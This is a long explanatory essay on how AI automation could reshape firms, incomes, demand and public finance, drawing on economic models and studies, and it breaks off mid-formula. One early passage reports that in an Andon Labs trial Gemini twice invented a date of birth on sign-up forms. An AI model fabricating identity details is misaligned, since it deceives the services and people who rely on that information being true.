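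American law leaves more room for AI control in limited liability companies, which don't need a board. Their founding agreements can set almost any method of making decisions, which could include following an algorithm. Davis (2026), in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees*, cites the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki, who argues that an algorithm controlling a company could in effect exercise the company's rights to own property, sign contracts and spend money on political campaigns. LoPucki thinks governments would find such control almost impossible to regulate, because companies can move to whichever state has the most convenient rules. Davis replies that governments could require companies to disclose their owners and directors, and bar anything that isn't human from owning a company.

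A company with no human members would be harder to keep going. Some legal scholars have suggested that a founder could set up a limited liability company, hand control to an algorithm and resign as its only member. In Delaware, a company without members normally has to dissolve unless a new member joins, usually within 90 days. The new member can be another company, but the chain of ownership usually ends with a person. Courts have hardly tested any of these arrangements.

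AI founders also have trouble because websites are designed for human account holders. During Andon Labs' trial, some sign-up forms asked for a date of birth. Gemini twice made one up, while Claude refused to because it would be "a false statement about identity". Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf.

A company run by AI might not need many people. *Looking back from 2041* imagines firms that keep human boards because the law requires them, but whose directors leave much or all of their work to AI. In Britain, a director who signed whatever the AI proposed would break the duty to use independent judgement. But usually only the company, or shareholders acting on its behalf, can sue over that, and they might not want to while profits were good.

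## How would AI change the size and structure of firms?

An AI-run company could have one owner and no staff, or it could own every bakery in the country. This matters for the claim because firm size affects what workers can demand and what customers pay.

Economists usually start with Ronald Coase's 1937 question of why firms exist if prices coordinate buyers and sellers so well. A bakery could in principle hire a different baker every morning, rent an oven by the hour and pay a stranger to sweep up. As *Why Transaction Cost Economics Failed and How to Fix It* (2024) recounts, Coase answered that using a market has costs. Somebody has to find out who sells what and at what price, agree terms, and make sure the other side keeps to them. Economists now call these transaction costs. A firm avoids many of them by employing people and telling them what to do. Managing people also has costs, so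 a firm stops growing when doing one more task itself would cost more than buying it in.

### Make or buy

Suppose the chain of twenty bakeries needs 120 contracts checked every year. An outside lawyer charges £140 for each, and finding, briefing and checking up on the lawyer takes another £60 of staff time. That is £200 a contract, or £24,000 a year. Doing the work in-house would cost £30,000 a year to maintain the expertise, plus £50 a contract, or £36,000 in all. So the chain buys. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, give the general rule. A firm should do the work itself if:

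number of contracts ≥ fixed cost ÷ (outside cost per contract − inside cost per contract)

Here the threshold is £30,000 ÷ £150, or 200 contracts. If AI halves the fixed cost, the threshold drops to 100 and the chain brings the work in-house. But if AI also lets the lawyer charge £80 and cuts the staff time to £20, the outside cost falls to £100, the threshold rises to 300, and the chain goes back to buying the work from outside. Zhang and colleagues therefore conclude that one can't predict from theory alone which way the boundary of the firm will move.

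In America, the split between in-house and outside legal work has hardly changed. Of the lawyers in private employment, 29.0 per cent worked outside the legal services industry in 2024, compared with 28.7 per cent in 2019. One reason may be that AI is still unreliable at long legal tasks. In an October 2026 test by Zhang and colleagues, who work for a company that makes such tests, the best model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks. Households have changed more. In fiscal 2025, people represented themselves in 16.8 per cent of federal civil cases not brought by prisoners, after nearly two decades in which the share stayed between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent.

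AI also makes it cheaper to run a large organisation. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) discusses an older model by the economist Oliver Williamson, in which each layer of management loses some of what top managers intended. If each layer passes on 90 per cent, 66 per cent remains after four layers. If AI reporting raised the rate to 98 per cent a layer, 92 per cent would remain, and the firm would have room to add more layers.

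### Why firms might shrink

Transaction costs are mostly the cost of people's time. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that AI agents could search, negotiate, and write and monitor contracts at very low cost. An agent buying flour could ask hundreds of mills for quotes at once and haggle for weeks. One of their examples is an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a summer 2027 rental. If buying were this cheap, a firm would have less reason to do things itself.

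The agent still has to know what its owner wants. Shahidi and colleagues note that selling a house is fairly simple because most sellers care about price and speed, while a buyer may care about dozens of things. By the same logic, buying flour should be easier for an agent than choosing an advertising campaign. Agents may also have trouble dealing with each other. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) introduces a test of whether self-interested agents can bargain their way to cooperation, and notes that there has been little research on contracts that agents negotiate and carry out themselves.

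Accountability may also lead firms to keep work in-house. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) accepts that AI makes markets cheaper to use, but adds that a firm may have to defend whatever it buys. For example, a bakery that gets its allergen labels from an outside AI service is still accountable to a customer who falls ill because a label was wrong.

Klein and Wieczorek try to work out when a firm could safely hand most of its work to outside specialists. They founded a company that builds software for such firms, so they have an interest in the answer. Their model starts with the work of connecting separate components. For example, the till has to send sales to the stock program, which has to send orders to the supplier. If every pair of components needs its own link, *n* components need *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 links, so ten need 45 and a hundred need 4,950. If they all use one shared standard, each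 connects to it once, so a hundred components need only a hundred links.

Earlier shared standards often broke when somebody changed one program. Klein and Wieczorek think AI can cope better because it can translate between formats that don't quite match. *Going Headless?* (2026) makes the related argument that customers used to pay firms for ready-made packages of AI software because the parts were hard to connect, and that they will pay less for any part that an agent can now connect cheaply.

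Somebody must still check the work. In Klein and Wieczorek's model, checking a task that involves *k* suppliers costs:

*b* × *k*^γ + *d* × *q* × *k*²

The first term is the cost of checking each supplier's work with standard tests. The second is the cost of making sure the suppliers' work agrees, and *q* measures how much of it has to agree. The constants *b* and *d* set the scale of each cost. If γ is 0.5, going from 4 suppliers to 16 doubles the first term but makes the second 16 times as large. Small specialists could therefore take over research or marketing, where most pieces of work are independent, but they would struggle with a bank's ledger, where every entry has to match. The case for small firms depends on γ being below 1. Klein and Wieczorek assume that it is, and they haven't yet tested the model on data about firm sizes.

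AI is expected to affect firm size differently across industries. Firms in law, medicine and software should get smaller, because knowledge there goes out of date quickly and a specialist can spread the cost of keeping up over hundreds of clients. In logistics, manufacturing and routine transactions, knowledge is more stable, so cheaper management should make firms larger.

### Why firms might grow

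Counting links also supports the opposite forecast, that firms will grow. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) point out that a head office reduces the number of links just as a shared standard does, because each branch needs only one link to it. So cheaper coordination could break firms up if the hub is an open standard, or enlarge them if one company owns it.

In 1945, Friedrich Hayek gave the classic reason why a central hub can't run everything. He was answering economists who believed that a planning board could set prices and production targets for a whole economy. He objected that the board could never have the information it needed. Much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is about to travel half empty. The people who know these things often can't put them into words, and a report might arrive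 too late to be useful. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should decide, using prices to learn what they need to know about everyone else. A firm's head office has the same problem on a smaller scale.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig use a chain of cafés as an example. A manager who owns her café can keep trading if she falls out with the chain, so she benefits from learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat whether or not she stays. If the chain owns the building and the ovens, that knowledge is worth little to her once she leaves, so she has less reason to acquire it. As long as only she has the knowledge, the café makes more money if she owns it.

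AI can help a head office manage its branches in two ways. It can learn from till receipts, recordings and the habits of the best staff, turning local knowledge into data that head office can own. It also lets head office handle far more information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite an estimate that conscious human reasoning handles as little as 60 bits a second, so in the past even a head office with perfect data couldn't have thought about every branch.

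Their model gives a condition under which central ownership is certainly better:

coordination gain > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + *a* × (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1))

*N* is the number of branches and *K* is how many of them head office can handle. The coordination gain is the factor by which the value of extra effort rises when head office runs the branches together. *a* is the share of the value of her effort that a manager could still get without the chain. With twenty branches and *a* at 0.2, the coordination gain must be at least 4.9 if head office can handle only five branches, but only 1.22 if AI lets it handle all twenty.

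Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that AI will bring larger firms, fewer competitors in each industry and less freedom for local managers. Their early evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Its co-founder said the company had "removed the decision-making process from the store level". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers chose what each one stocked. The four largest firms' share of American retail rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

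Nearly all of this happened before modern AI, and takeovers explain some of it. Computers may have helped, since firms that invest more in information technology tend to grow and gain market share. But Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that they grow mainly in sales, not headcount. A firm can therefore gain market power while employing fewer people, and under full automation it could dominate an industry without employing anyone.

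### Goldfarb's reply

The economist Avi Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, argues that AI can also move know-how from head office to local owners. In a franchise, much of the unwritten expertise is at head office, in marketing and supply chains, while the local routines are already in the manual. With good enough AI, a café owner could forecast demand and manage stock as well as the chain does, and might not need the chain. Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI did as well as teams without it. He expects AI to spread quickly, since 40 per cent of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI by late 2024.

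His argument is stronger for skills than for data. A café owner can rent a forecasting model, but not the sales records of 5,000 other cafés. His example of small sellers on Amazon's marketplace has a similar weakness. The sellers choose their own products and prices, but Amazon owns the marketplace and sets the fees.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has predicted that one person with AI could build a billion-dollar company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig see this as a sign of concentration, while Goldfarb thinks it could equally be radical decentralisation. Such a firm would be a huge business with almost no employees. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs (2025) point out in *Transformative AI and Firms* that anyone else with the same AI could copy its structure, so it might not stay huge for long.

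### Who gains when AI joins the hierarchy

Firms also exist to save experts' time. In Ide and Talamàs's *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), routine workers solve the problems they can and pass the rest to an expert. Suppose each worker can solve 60 per cent of problems, the expert can solve 90 per cent, and answering a question takes the expert half as long as doing a job. Each worker then takes up a fifth of the expert's time, so one expert can support five workers. Together the six solve an average of 4.5 problems, against 3.9 if they each worked alone.

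Ide and Talamàs then add AI, comparing AI that can do whole jobs by itself with AI that can only advise people. The table shows their formulas' results when people's knowledge is spread evenly from nothing to everything and compute is plentiful. An income of 1 equals the value of one solved problem.

| | Income of the least knowledgeable person | Income of the most knowledgeable person |
|---|---|---|
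| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 |
| AI that solves 42.5% of problems and can work alone | 0.27 | 2.00 |
| AI that solves 85% and can work alone | 0.43 | 2.00 |
| AI that solves 85% but can only advise | 0.85 | 1.24 |

The weaker AI takes routine jobs, competing with the least knowledgeable people, and the best experts stop supervising those people and supervise AI instead. According to the earlier abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2024), this kind of AI also leads to smaller firms.

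The stronger AI also takes the expert's role. The least knowledgeable people gain because they can get good advice cheaply, and the most knowledgeable gain because AI does their routine work. People in the middle lose. The income of someone who can solve exactly 85 per cent of problems falls from 1.00 to 0.85, because a firm can rent compute with the same ability.

If the same AI can only advise, it helps the least knowledgeable workers most, since it can't take their jobs. But total output is lower than with AI that can work alone, because some compute sits idle. The AI's owners also earn nothing, instead of 0.85 for each unit of compute.

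This fits the American payroll data, in which young people did worse where AI took over whole tasks. But the model covers only knowledge work, and in it the most knowledgeable people gain only if AI leaves some problems unsolved. If AI could solve every problem, these people would lose too. If there were also more compute than work to do, everyone who knew less than the AI would be unemployed.

### What this means for workers and customers

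Klein and Wieczorek argue that small firms have to pay their few key people well, because losing one key engineer is a disaster for a firm of ten but barely noticeable in a firm of 10,000. They add that this works only if the companies that supply the AI don't charge so much that they take the profits. They expect lower pay for people whose work is easy to replace, whether they are employees or outside suppliers. Many of those outside suppliers could end up like Uber drivers, independent in name but dependent on the platform's owner.

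In large centralised firms, workers would lose bargaining power more directly. The café manager could ask for a raise because the chain needed what she knew. Once the chain's software has learned it, a replacement can do her job from the first day. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that people would then have less reason to learn skills. Workers also have fewer employers to choose from in industries with fewer firms.

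Under full automation nobody would have a job to bargain over, but the number of competing firms would still affect prices. The machine in the first bakery cost £30 a day and made 240 loaves, or 12.5p a loaf before flour and power. If many bakeries owned such machines, competition should push the price of a loaf down towards 12.5p plus the cost of flour and power. A single chain that owned them all could keep charging £1 on top of the flour and power.

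AI agents could help customers find the cheapest loaf. Shahidi and colleagues think agents would be hard to sway with advertising and good at avoiding the unsuitable phone contracts that firms profit from. But firms could respond by making their prices harder to compare, or by using what agents reveal about customers to charge each one as much as they will pay. A shopping platform's own agent might also steer customers towards whatever suits the platform. Price differences between sellers largely survived the internet, though many economists had expected it to eliminate them.

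Prices can rise when cheaper alternatives appear. The largest American law firms increased their revenue by 13 per cent in 2025 while their billable hours barely grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest that as AI improves cheaper rivals, the clients who care most about price leave, and premium firms can charge the rest more. They don't show that AI caused the revenue increase, and work was already moving between law firms before generative AI.

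Competition among firms that sell to the public may not be enough either. Chatterji and colleagues warn that if only a few companies control the most capable AI, they will raise costs for every firm that uses it. For example, a town with fifty competing bakeries could still pay too much for bread if they all rented their machines from the same supplier.

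## Who would receive the income, and who would buy the goods?

Cheap goods help only people who have some money. If full automation shifted most income from workers to owners of capital, a person's income would depend mainly on how much capital they had, unless the state helped.

### How the need for workers has limited inequality

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because rich people save more than poor people and earn better returns. He argued that this continues until a war or some other shock destroys their fortunes. In December 2025, Trammell and Patel concluded in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that he was wrong about the past but would probably be right about a fully automated future.

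They think the past was different because machines needed people. With the same number of workers, each extra machine adds less than the last, while workers' time becomes more valuable because they have more to work with.

Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to people who own the wells in a desert. Suppose the owners sell 1,000 litres a day at £1 a litre. They dig more wells and sell 2,000 litres, but the price drops to 40p, so their takings fall from £1,000 to £800 and their customers get twice as much water for less money. Capital and labour are gross complements if adding capital lowers capital's share of income, as it does here. They are gross substitutes if adding capital raises that share. The desert equivalent would be the price falling only to 70p, which would raise the owners' takings to £1,400.

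So far capital and labour seem to have been complements. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that firms, at least in America, do not easily replace labour with capital. Capital's share of income in rich countries also stayed between 20 and 40 per cent for most of its history, while the amount of capital grew enormously. Trammell said on Patel's podcast in June 2026 that capital receives only about half of what Americans spend even on computers and electronics, counting everyone who helped to make the parts and machines.

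If full automation meant that robots could build, run and repair other robots, an extra robot would stay useful however many there were. Owners who accumulated more would take a growing share of income, and a shortage of workers would no longer correct it.

### Who owns the capital?

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for American wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

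The richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of publicly traded shares, the next 9 per cent own 39 per cent, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. Shares are claims on the companies that would own the robots, and the Gini coefficient for their ownership is over 0.9.

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. About half the wealth of the poorer half is property, usually a share of the family home. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost the worst asset to own during automation, because nobody can use it to make chips, robots or electricity. Its value comes mainly from the building, which slowly wears out, and from being near other people, rather than from the land, since the price of the median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect both the building and its closeness to other people to matter less, though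 people may still pay a good deal to live near friends and decent restaurants.

If everyone then saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same return, inequality would at least stop growing, perhaps at a Gini coefficient of 0.95. Small differences in either would keep it growing. Suppose one family's £1 million grows by 8 per cent a year and another's £10,000 grows by 4 per cent. Over fifty years, the richer family would go from having 100 times as much as the poorer one to about 660 times as much. In today's economy, the poorer family could gain from the richer one's investments through higher wages.

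Richer families can earn more partly because they can buy into companies that don't sell shares to the public. Trammell and Patel report that private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent today. They attribute the rise to the growing importance of secret technology, whose value ordinary investors can't judge. Companies might also have less reason to list on the stock exchange if a few people owned nearly all the wealth.

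New companies have created new fortunes because founders and early employees often start out with little. That would stop if the founder were software owned by existing investors.

Trammell was less worried on the podcast about ordinary people's access to investments. He pointed out that private companies still make up well under a fifth of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and guessed that buying a slice of the whole economy would get easier. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026. It's unclear whether AI companies will keep most of the profits. Imas said the benefits of electricity went largely to the people and firms that used it, whereas social media platforms kept the gains from their technology. If free models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, AI may be more like electricity, and an ordinary share fund would capture much of the gain.

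Inheritance would matter more. Today, someone born poor can earn a wage, save some of it and retire with capital. Without wages, a child's prospects would depend on how much the parents owned per child and how much of it they passed on. An heir who squandered the money could never earn it back, and neither could the heir's children. Trammell and Patel therefore expect more families to use trusts that stop descendants from spending the capital.

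### Would capital take all the income?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise the capital share a good deal, but doubts that it would reach 100 per cent. People invest only if a machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and reward them for waiting. He puts that reward at 3 to 5 per cent a year. If returns fall below what investors need, they stop adding machines, and the capital share stops rising.

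An invented economy shows how this works. Each machine costs £100, and *k* is the number of machines per worker:

yearly output per worker = £25 × (√*k* + 1)²

Capital and labour are gross substitutes here, but people are still of some use.

| Machines per worker | Extra output a year from one more machine | Capital share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £50 | 50% |
| 4 | £37.50 | 67% |
| 10 | £33 | 76% |
| 100 | £27.50 | 91% |
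| 10,000 | £25 | 99% |

Suppose a machine costs £100. However many machines there are, one more adds at least £25 a year to output. If machines lose 10 per cent of their value each year and savers want a 3 per cent return, a machine has to earn £13 a year. Every machine earns more than that, so people keep investing and capital's share of output approaches 100 per cent. If machines lose 30 per cent a year, which Albrecht thinks plausible for cutting-edge AI hardware, they have to earn £33. Investment then stops at about ten machines per worker, with 24 per cent of output still going to labour.

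But AI hardware loses value mainly because better hardware replaces it, and this discourages investment less than wear and tear does. If next year's machines do the same work for 30 per cent less, £100 will buy machines that add at least £36 a year instead of £25. That is above the £33 needed to justify investment, so investment resumes.

Albrecht also mentions shortages of land or energy. These would be a firmer limit, but the income would then go to the owners of the land and energy.

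Albrecht's reply is stronger for the decades before full automation. He describes a long period in which capital's share of income might rise to 50, 60 or 70 per cent while people still had useful jobs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, objects that this misses the point, because Trammell and Patel are asking what happens once machines have replaced people in everything.

Mowshowitz agrees that their conclusion follows from their assumptions, but thinks they leave several of the most doubtful ones unstated. One is that people will still own most of the capital and make sensible decisions about it, although AI understands the economy far better than they do. Another is that courts and governments will keep enforcing property rights, however large the fortunes get. If AI systems could own property, those instructed to maximise returns would accumulate wealth faster than human owners, and even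 the heirs of today's billionaires would end up with a tiny share.

Mowshowitz also disputes that inequality would be bad in itself. Someone with a thousand times today's income might not care that somebody else owned a galaxy, unless that person's wealth gave them power over everyone else. But Mowshowitz rejects the idea that markets alone would provide for everyone. Though prices would fall, people with neither capital nor useful work would still starve unless somebody gave them an income.

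### Could growth make up for a smaller share?

As with wages, how well most people did would depend on how fast the economy grew. In the next invented example, the bottom 90 per cent receive 70 per cent of all wages and 10 per cent of capital income, before taxes and benefits. The 10 per cent figure is slightly generous, since they own only 7 per cent of American shares.

| | GDP | Labour share | Income of bottom 90% | Income of top 10% |
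|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 60% | 46 | 54 |
| After, GDP doubles | 200 | 5% | 26 | 174 |
| After, GDP quadruples | 400 | 5% | 52 | 348 |

In the first row, the bottom 90 per cent get 42 from wages and 4 from capital. When GDP doubles, they get 7 from wages and 19 from capital, so their total income falls by more than two fifths. When GDP quadruples, they are slightly better off than at the start, but the average person in the top 10 per cent then gets about 60 times as much as the average person below, up from about 11 times.

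GDP has to grow from 100 to about 354 for the bottom 90 per cent to break even. That takes about 43 years at 3 per cent annual growth and about 13 years at 10 per cent. How fast the labour share falls therefore matters as much as how far. If it fell to 5 per cent within ten years, most people would be poorer for a long time unless growth was extraordinarily fast.

An average for nine tenths of the population also hides big differences. If the poorer half receive 20 per cent of wages and 1 per cent of capital income, their income falls from 12.4 to 7.8 even though GDP quadruples. The economy would have to grow to more than six times its original size for them to recover their original income.

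*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) gets the same result from a model in which households differ in skill and savings. Automation raises total consumption by 18 per cent and capital by 63 per cent, and total wages also rise. But low-skilled households with few savings consume less than they would have without automation, because machines cut the value of their work and they have hardly any assets to make up for it.

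On the podcast, Trammell gave a reason to be more optimistic. If machines became productive enough to do most jobs, modest savings would go much further, because returns on investment would be very high or the prices of most goods would fall quickly. This would help a household with £20,000 in shares, but not the quarter of Americans with nothing.

### Poor countries

Poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones over the past 75 years or so, which economists call catch-up growth. They can import existing equipment that makes their workers far more productive, while rich countries need new technology to grow. Trammell and Patel, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that full automation would remove this advantage, because a robot factory would gain nothing from being near underemployed workers. Countries' relative incomes per person would then stay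 roughly in proportion to the capital they started with.

A poor country might still attract factories because land or electricity was cheap, but the profits would go to the factories' owners, who would mostly live abroad. Natural resources would help some countries, and American firms are already building data centres in the Gulf because of its oil. But Trammell and Patel estimate that owners of natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of world income. Even if the poorest countries owned all the world's resources, they probably wouldn't receive much more than that for a long time. Foreigners also own some of these countries' resources, including about half of South Africa's.

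Rich countries might also stop importing simple manufactured goods, because their own machines could make them as cheaply. Imas told Patel that economists had neglected what this would mean for developing countries. The most practical suggestion on the podcast was that countries such as Nigeria should buy shares in the world economy now, before the returns arrive, but the people who most need those returns have the least to invest. Retraining could also help if automation takes decades. A country can sometimes skip a stage of development, as Nigeria did by adopting mobile banking more widely than Germany, but this raises wages only while firms still want workers.

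### Who would buy the goods?

Many people think that capitalism could not survive mass unemployment, because workers are also customers. Marx observed in his notebooks of 1857–58 that each capitalist wants his own workers to live cheaply but hopes that everyone else's will spend. In the third volume of *Capital*, he gave the poverty of the mass of consumers as the ultimate cause of crises. But he did not think higher wages would prevent them, and pointed out in the second volume that wages usually rise just before a crisis.

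The American writer Martin Ford applied the argument to automation in *The Lights in the Tunnel* (2009). The people who rely on jobs for their income also buy the products, so Ford concluded that "an economy driven by mass-market production must ultimately go into decline".

In February 2026 a version of this argument unsettled the stock market. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* imagines a near future in which AI exceeds every expectation and the economy shrinks. Firms replace office staff with AI, the dismissed staff spend less, and falling sales push firms to cut costs by buying more AI, in a loop with "no natural brake". The essay calls the result "ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates because "machines spend zero dollars on discretionary goods" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

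*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) shows why firms might keep replacing workers with AI even if they could all foresee the lost sales. Suppose ten firms sell to the same workers, and one firm replaces a worker paid £100 a day with AI that costs £50 a day. The worker finds £30 a day elsewhere and spends 80 per cent of any income on the ten firms' goods, so the firms' combined sales fall by £56 a day. The firm that dismissed the worker saves £50 and bears only a tenth of the loss, £5.60. If all ten firms do the same, each saves £50 a day but loses £56 in sales.

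The firms' owners would spend some of the savings. To replace the lost sales in this example, they would have to spend £56 for every £50 saved, which is impossible. If the AI cost only £20 a day, the saving would be £80 and they would have to spend 70 per cent of it on the same goods. *The AI Layoff Trap* therefore concludes that owners' spending would reduce the problem without removing it. But the model covers only one industry. Money that owners spend or invest elsewhere still becomes somebody's sales, as does the money firms pay for the AI.

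### A slump or a permanent collapse?

The whole economy would shrink only if nobody spent the money that workers used to spend. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, Imas works out when this could happen, starting with an imaginary island of 100 workers and ten owners. Once machines do all the fishing and coconut picking, the workers earn nothing. The owners each want ten fish and ten coconuts a day, so the island sells 200 items a day, although its machines could produce 10,000.

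Imas then gives a numerical example for a larger economy. People spend a basic 38 whatever they earn, plus 90p of each pound of income if they are workers or 20p if they are owners. If workers get 60 per cent of income, this extra spending averages 62p per pound, and output settles at 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62), or 100. Automation then cuts the workers' share to 5 per cent, and the average falls to 23.5p. Prices fall by 30 per cent, but people already have most of what they want, so basic spending rises only to 40. Output drops to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235), or about 52.

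Output would not have fallen if basic spending had doubled to about 77 instead. Like Trammell, Imas expects people to keep finding new things to want, and owners might spend heavily on life-extending treatments.

The example's most important omission is investment. Savings can pay for more machines, and building those machines is also spending. On the podcast, Trammell and Imas agreed that the economy would shrink only if owners did not want to consume any more and also refused to invest. Patel thought it would be crazy for owners with AGI not to build more data centres to run it on. He pointed out that Mark Zuckerberg already keeps most of his fortune in Meta shares and would rather see the company build data centres than pay him dividends to spend.

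An economy could in principle keep growing while most of its output was machines for making more machines. The state could also be a large customer, and it could give people money to spend.

Some writers expect AI systems to become customers. Rushkoff, in *When AIs become consumers*, describes this as the way AI billionaires hope to keep making money without well-paid human buyers. AI agents need computing and electricity, but an agent that buys these for a company adds to the company's costs, which the company has to recover from somebody. An agent would be a customer in its own right only if it had its own money and aims. Its spending would then keep sales up, but it would not help people without an income.

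A permanent collapse for lack of customers therefore looks unlikely, but a slump on the way to full automation is more plausible. Layoffs can cut spending within months, while data centres and power stations take years to plan and build. In another of Imas's examples, firms would have to raise investment from 15 to over 50 per cent of output to replace the lost spending. Central banks can encourage investment by cutting interest rates, but not much below zero, and firms with idle machines may not want to borrow at any rate. In this example, output falls from 100 to about 37 if investment doesn't rise enough.

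Spending by a few technology companies and by rich households is less steady than spending by millions of workers. What the companies and rich households spend depends partly on share prices, so a crash could cut both groups' spending at the same time.

None of this had happened by late 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that a few days after the Citrini essay, the trading firm Citadel Securities replied that advertised vacancies for software engineers were 11 per cent higher than a year earlier. That is reasonable evidence that the spiral had not begun, but little evidence of what much more capable AI would do.

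On the podcast, Imas worried more about a slow "drip", in which people lose good jobs and take worse-paid ones, than about a slump. When telephone companies automated their switchboards between 1920 and 1940, most of the operators found other work, but at lower pay. A sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would be a national emergency, and the pandemic showed how quickly governments can spend in one, but a drip might never prompt that response.

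It would be worse still if AI were barely cheaper than people. If a firm replaces a worker on £100 a day with AI that costs £99, the worker loses £100 and the firm gains only £1. Trammell thinks this could happen, but only with unlucky timing, since AI good enough to replace whole professions would probably soon become much cheaper.

Imas also describes how automation could permanently shrink an economy by leaving it with too little saving. In *Robots Are Us*, Seth Benzell and colleagues model an economy in which people work when young and live on their savings when old. Software becomes more durable, so firms need fewer new programmers, and wages eventually fall. Young people then save less, which leaves less money to invest in equipment. In one simulation, national income rises by 7.8 per cent and then falls to 4.2 per cent below its starting point, and wages end up 25 per cent lower. With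 a much higher saving rate, people are permanently better off.

This problem is the opposite of Ford's, since people consume too much of their income. It depends on the young doing most of the saving. If rich owners keep reinvesting most of their returns, as Trammell and Patel expect, there would be no shortage of capital.

### Does profit need human labour?

Marx had another reason to think that capitalism could not do without workers, which has nothing to do with customers. He measured the value of goods by the labour time that it normally takes to make them. On this view, machines and materials only pass on the value that earlier workers put into them. New value comes from living labour, and profit is the part of it that workers don't get back as wages:

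rate of profit = surplus value ÷ (spending on machines and materials + spending on wages)

Suppose a firm spends £50 on machines and materials and £50 on wages, and its workers add £100 of new value. The surplus is £50, and the rate of profit is 50 per cent. Later the firm spends £90 on machines and materials and £10 on wages. If workers still add twice their wages, the surplus is £10 and the rate of profit is 10 per cent. With no workers, the surplus is zero. Marx listed several things that could slow this decline, including cheaper machines and harder work for the same pay, but none of them helps once the firm employs nobody.

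The profits of highly automated industries such as oil refining are consistent with Marx's theory that profit comes from workers' labour. He argued that competition spreads the total surplus across industries in proportion to their capital, so a refinery with few workers receives some of the surplus that workers elsewhere produced. An economy with no workers anywhere would be the real test of his theory.

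If 100 robots do all the work in an economy and there are 110 after a year, including replacements for any that wore out, the owners have earned a return of 10 per cent without any human labour. Measured in labour time, the robots are worth nothing, so Marx's formula for the rate of profit gives zero divided by zero, even though the owners have ten more robots. The Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev made essentially this point in 1898, when he showed that machines that reproduce themselves could yield a profit without human labour.

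Competition would push down the price of anything that was easy to copy, but it would not eliminate profit, contrary to what a follower of Marx might argue. Investors would stop building robots before the return reached zero, because they want some reward for waiting, and scarce land and energy would still earn rent. It is reasonable to say that an economy without wage labour would no longer be capitalism as Marx defined it, but this changes only what we call the system. The owners would still have the ten extra robots, and everyone else would still need a way to get bread.

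## Could taxes, cash payments or public ownership replace wages?

In *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, Matt Bruenig (2026) argues that rich countries worked out long ago how to support people without wages. Fewer than half of all Americans, counting children, have a job, and Americans move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Governments tax people who have incomes and spend the money on pensions, schools, health care and unemployment benefit.

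According to the IMF's *Understanding the Social State* (2022), this kind of support accounts for almost all the growth of government in the twentieth century. The size of government has since settled at around 30 per cent of national income in the United States, 40 per cent in Britain and 50 per cent in France and Sweden. Bruenig thinks that if AI put more people out of work, states would need to provide more of this support, and that a more productive economy would make this "easier to implement, not harder".

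The arithmetic supports him. In the previous section's example, GDP doubled, the labour share fell to 5 per cent, and the income of the bottom 90 per cent fell from 46 to 26. A new 13 per cent tax on all income, shared out equally, would bring their income back to 46. If GDP quadrupled instead, a 25 per cent tax would raise their income to 129, nearly three times the original 46.

But people without jobs today live mostly on other people's wages. Under full automation, the money would have to come from the owners of capital, and that is harder to arrange than Bruenig suggests.

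He also doubts that a few AI companies could collect most of the gains, because a service called OpenRouter lets customers switch easily among about 650 language models. Some are free to download and nearly as good as the best, so no company can charge much more than its costs. This is a fair point about the companies that make the models, and Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also expect AI software to earn a shrinking share of income in the long run. In their model, though, the income goes to the owners of the computers and robots that the software runs on, because those remain scarce.

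### Taxing an economy without wages

Rich countries raise much of their revenue from earnings. America's state pension, Social Security, relies on a payroll tax and is short of money even without mass automation. The Institute for New Economic Thinking cites a projection that Social Security's old-age fund will run out in late 2032, which would leave enough money to pay only 78 per cent of benefits.

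Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, work out the most that a tax on wages could raise. People work less as the tax rises, so beyond some rate the government loses money. In their model:

maximum revenue as a share of output = labour share ÷ (1 + ε × labour share)

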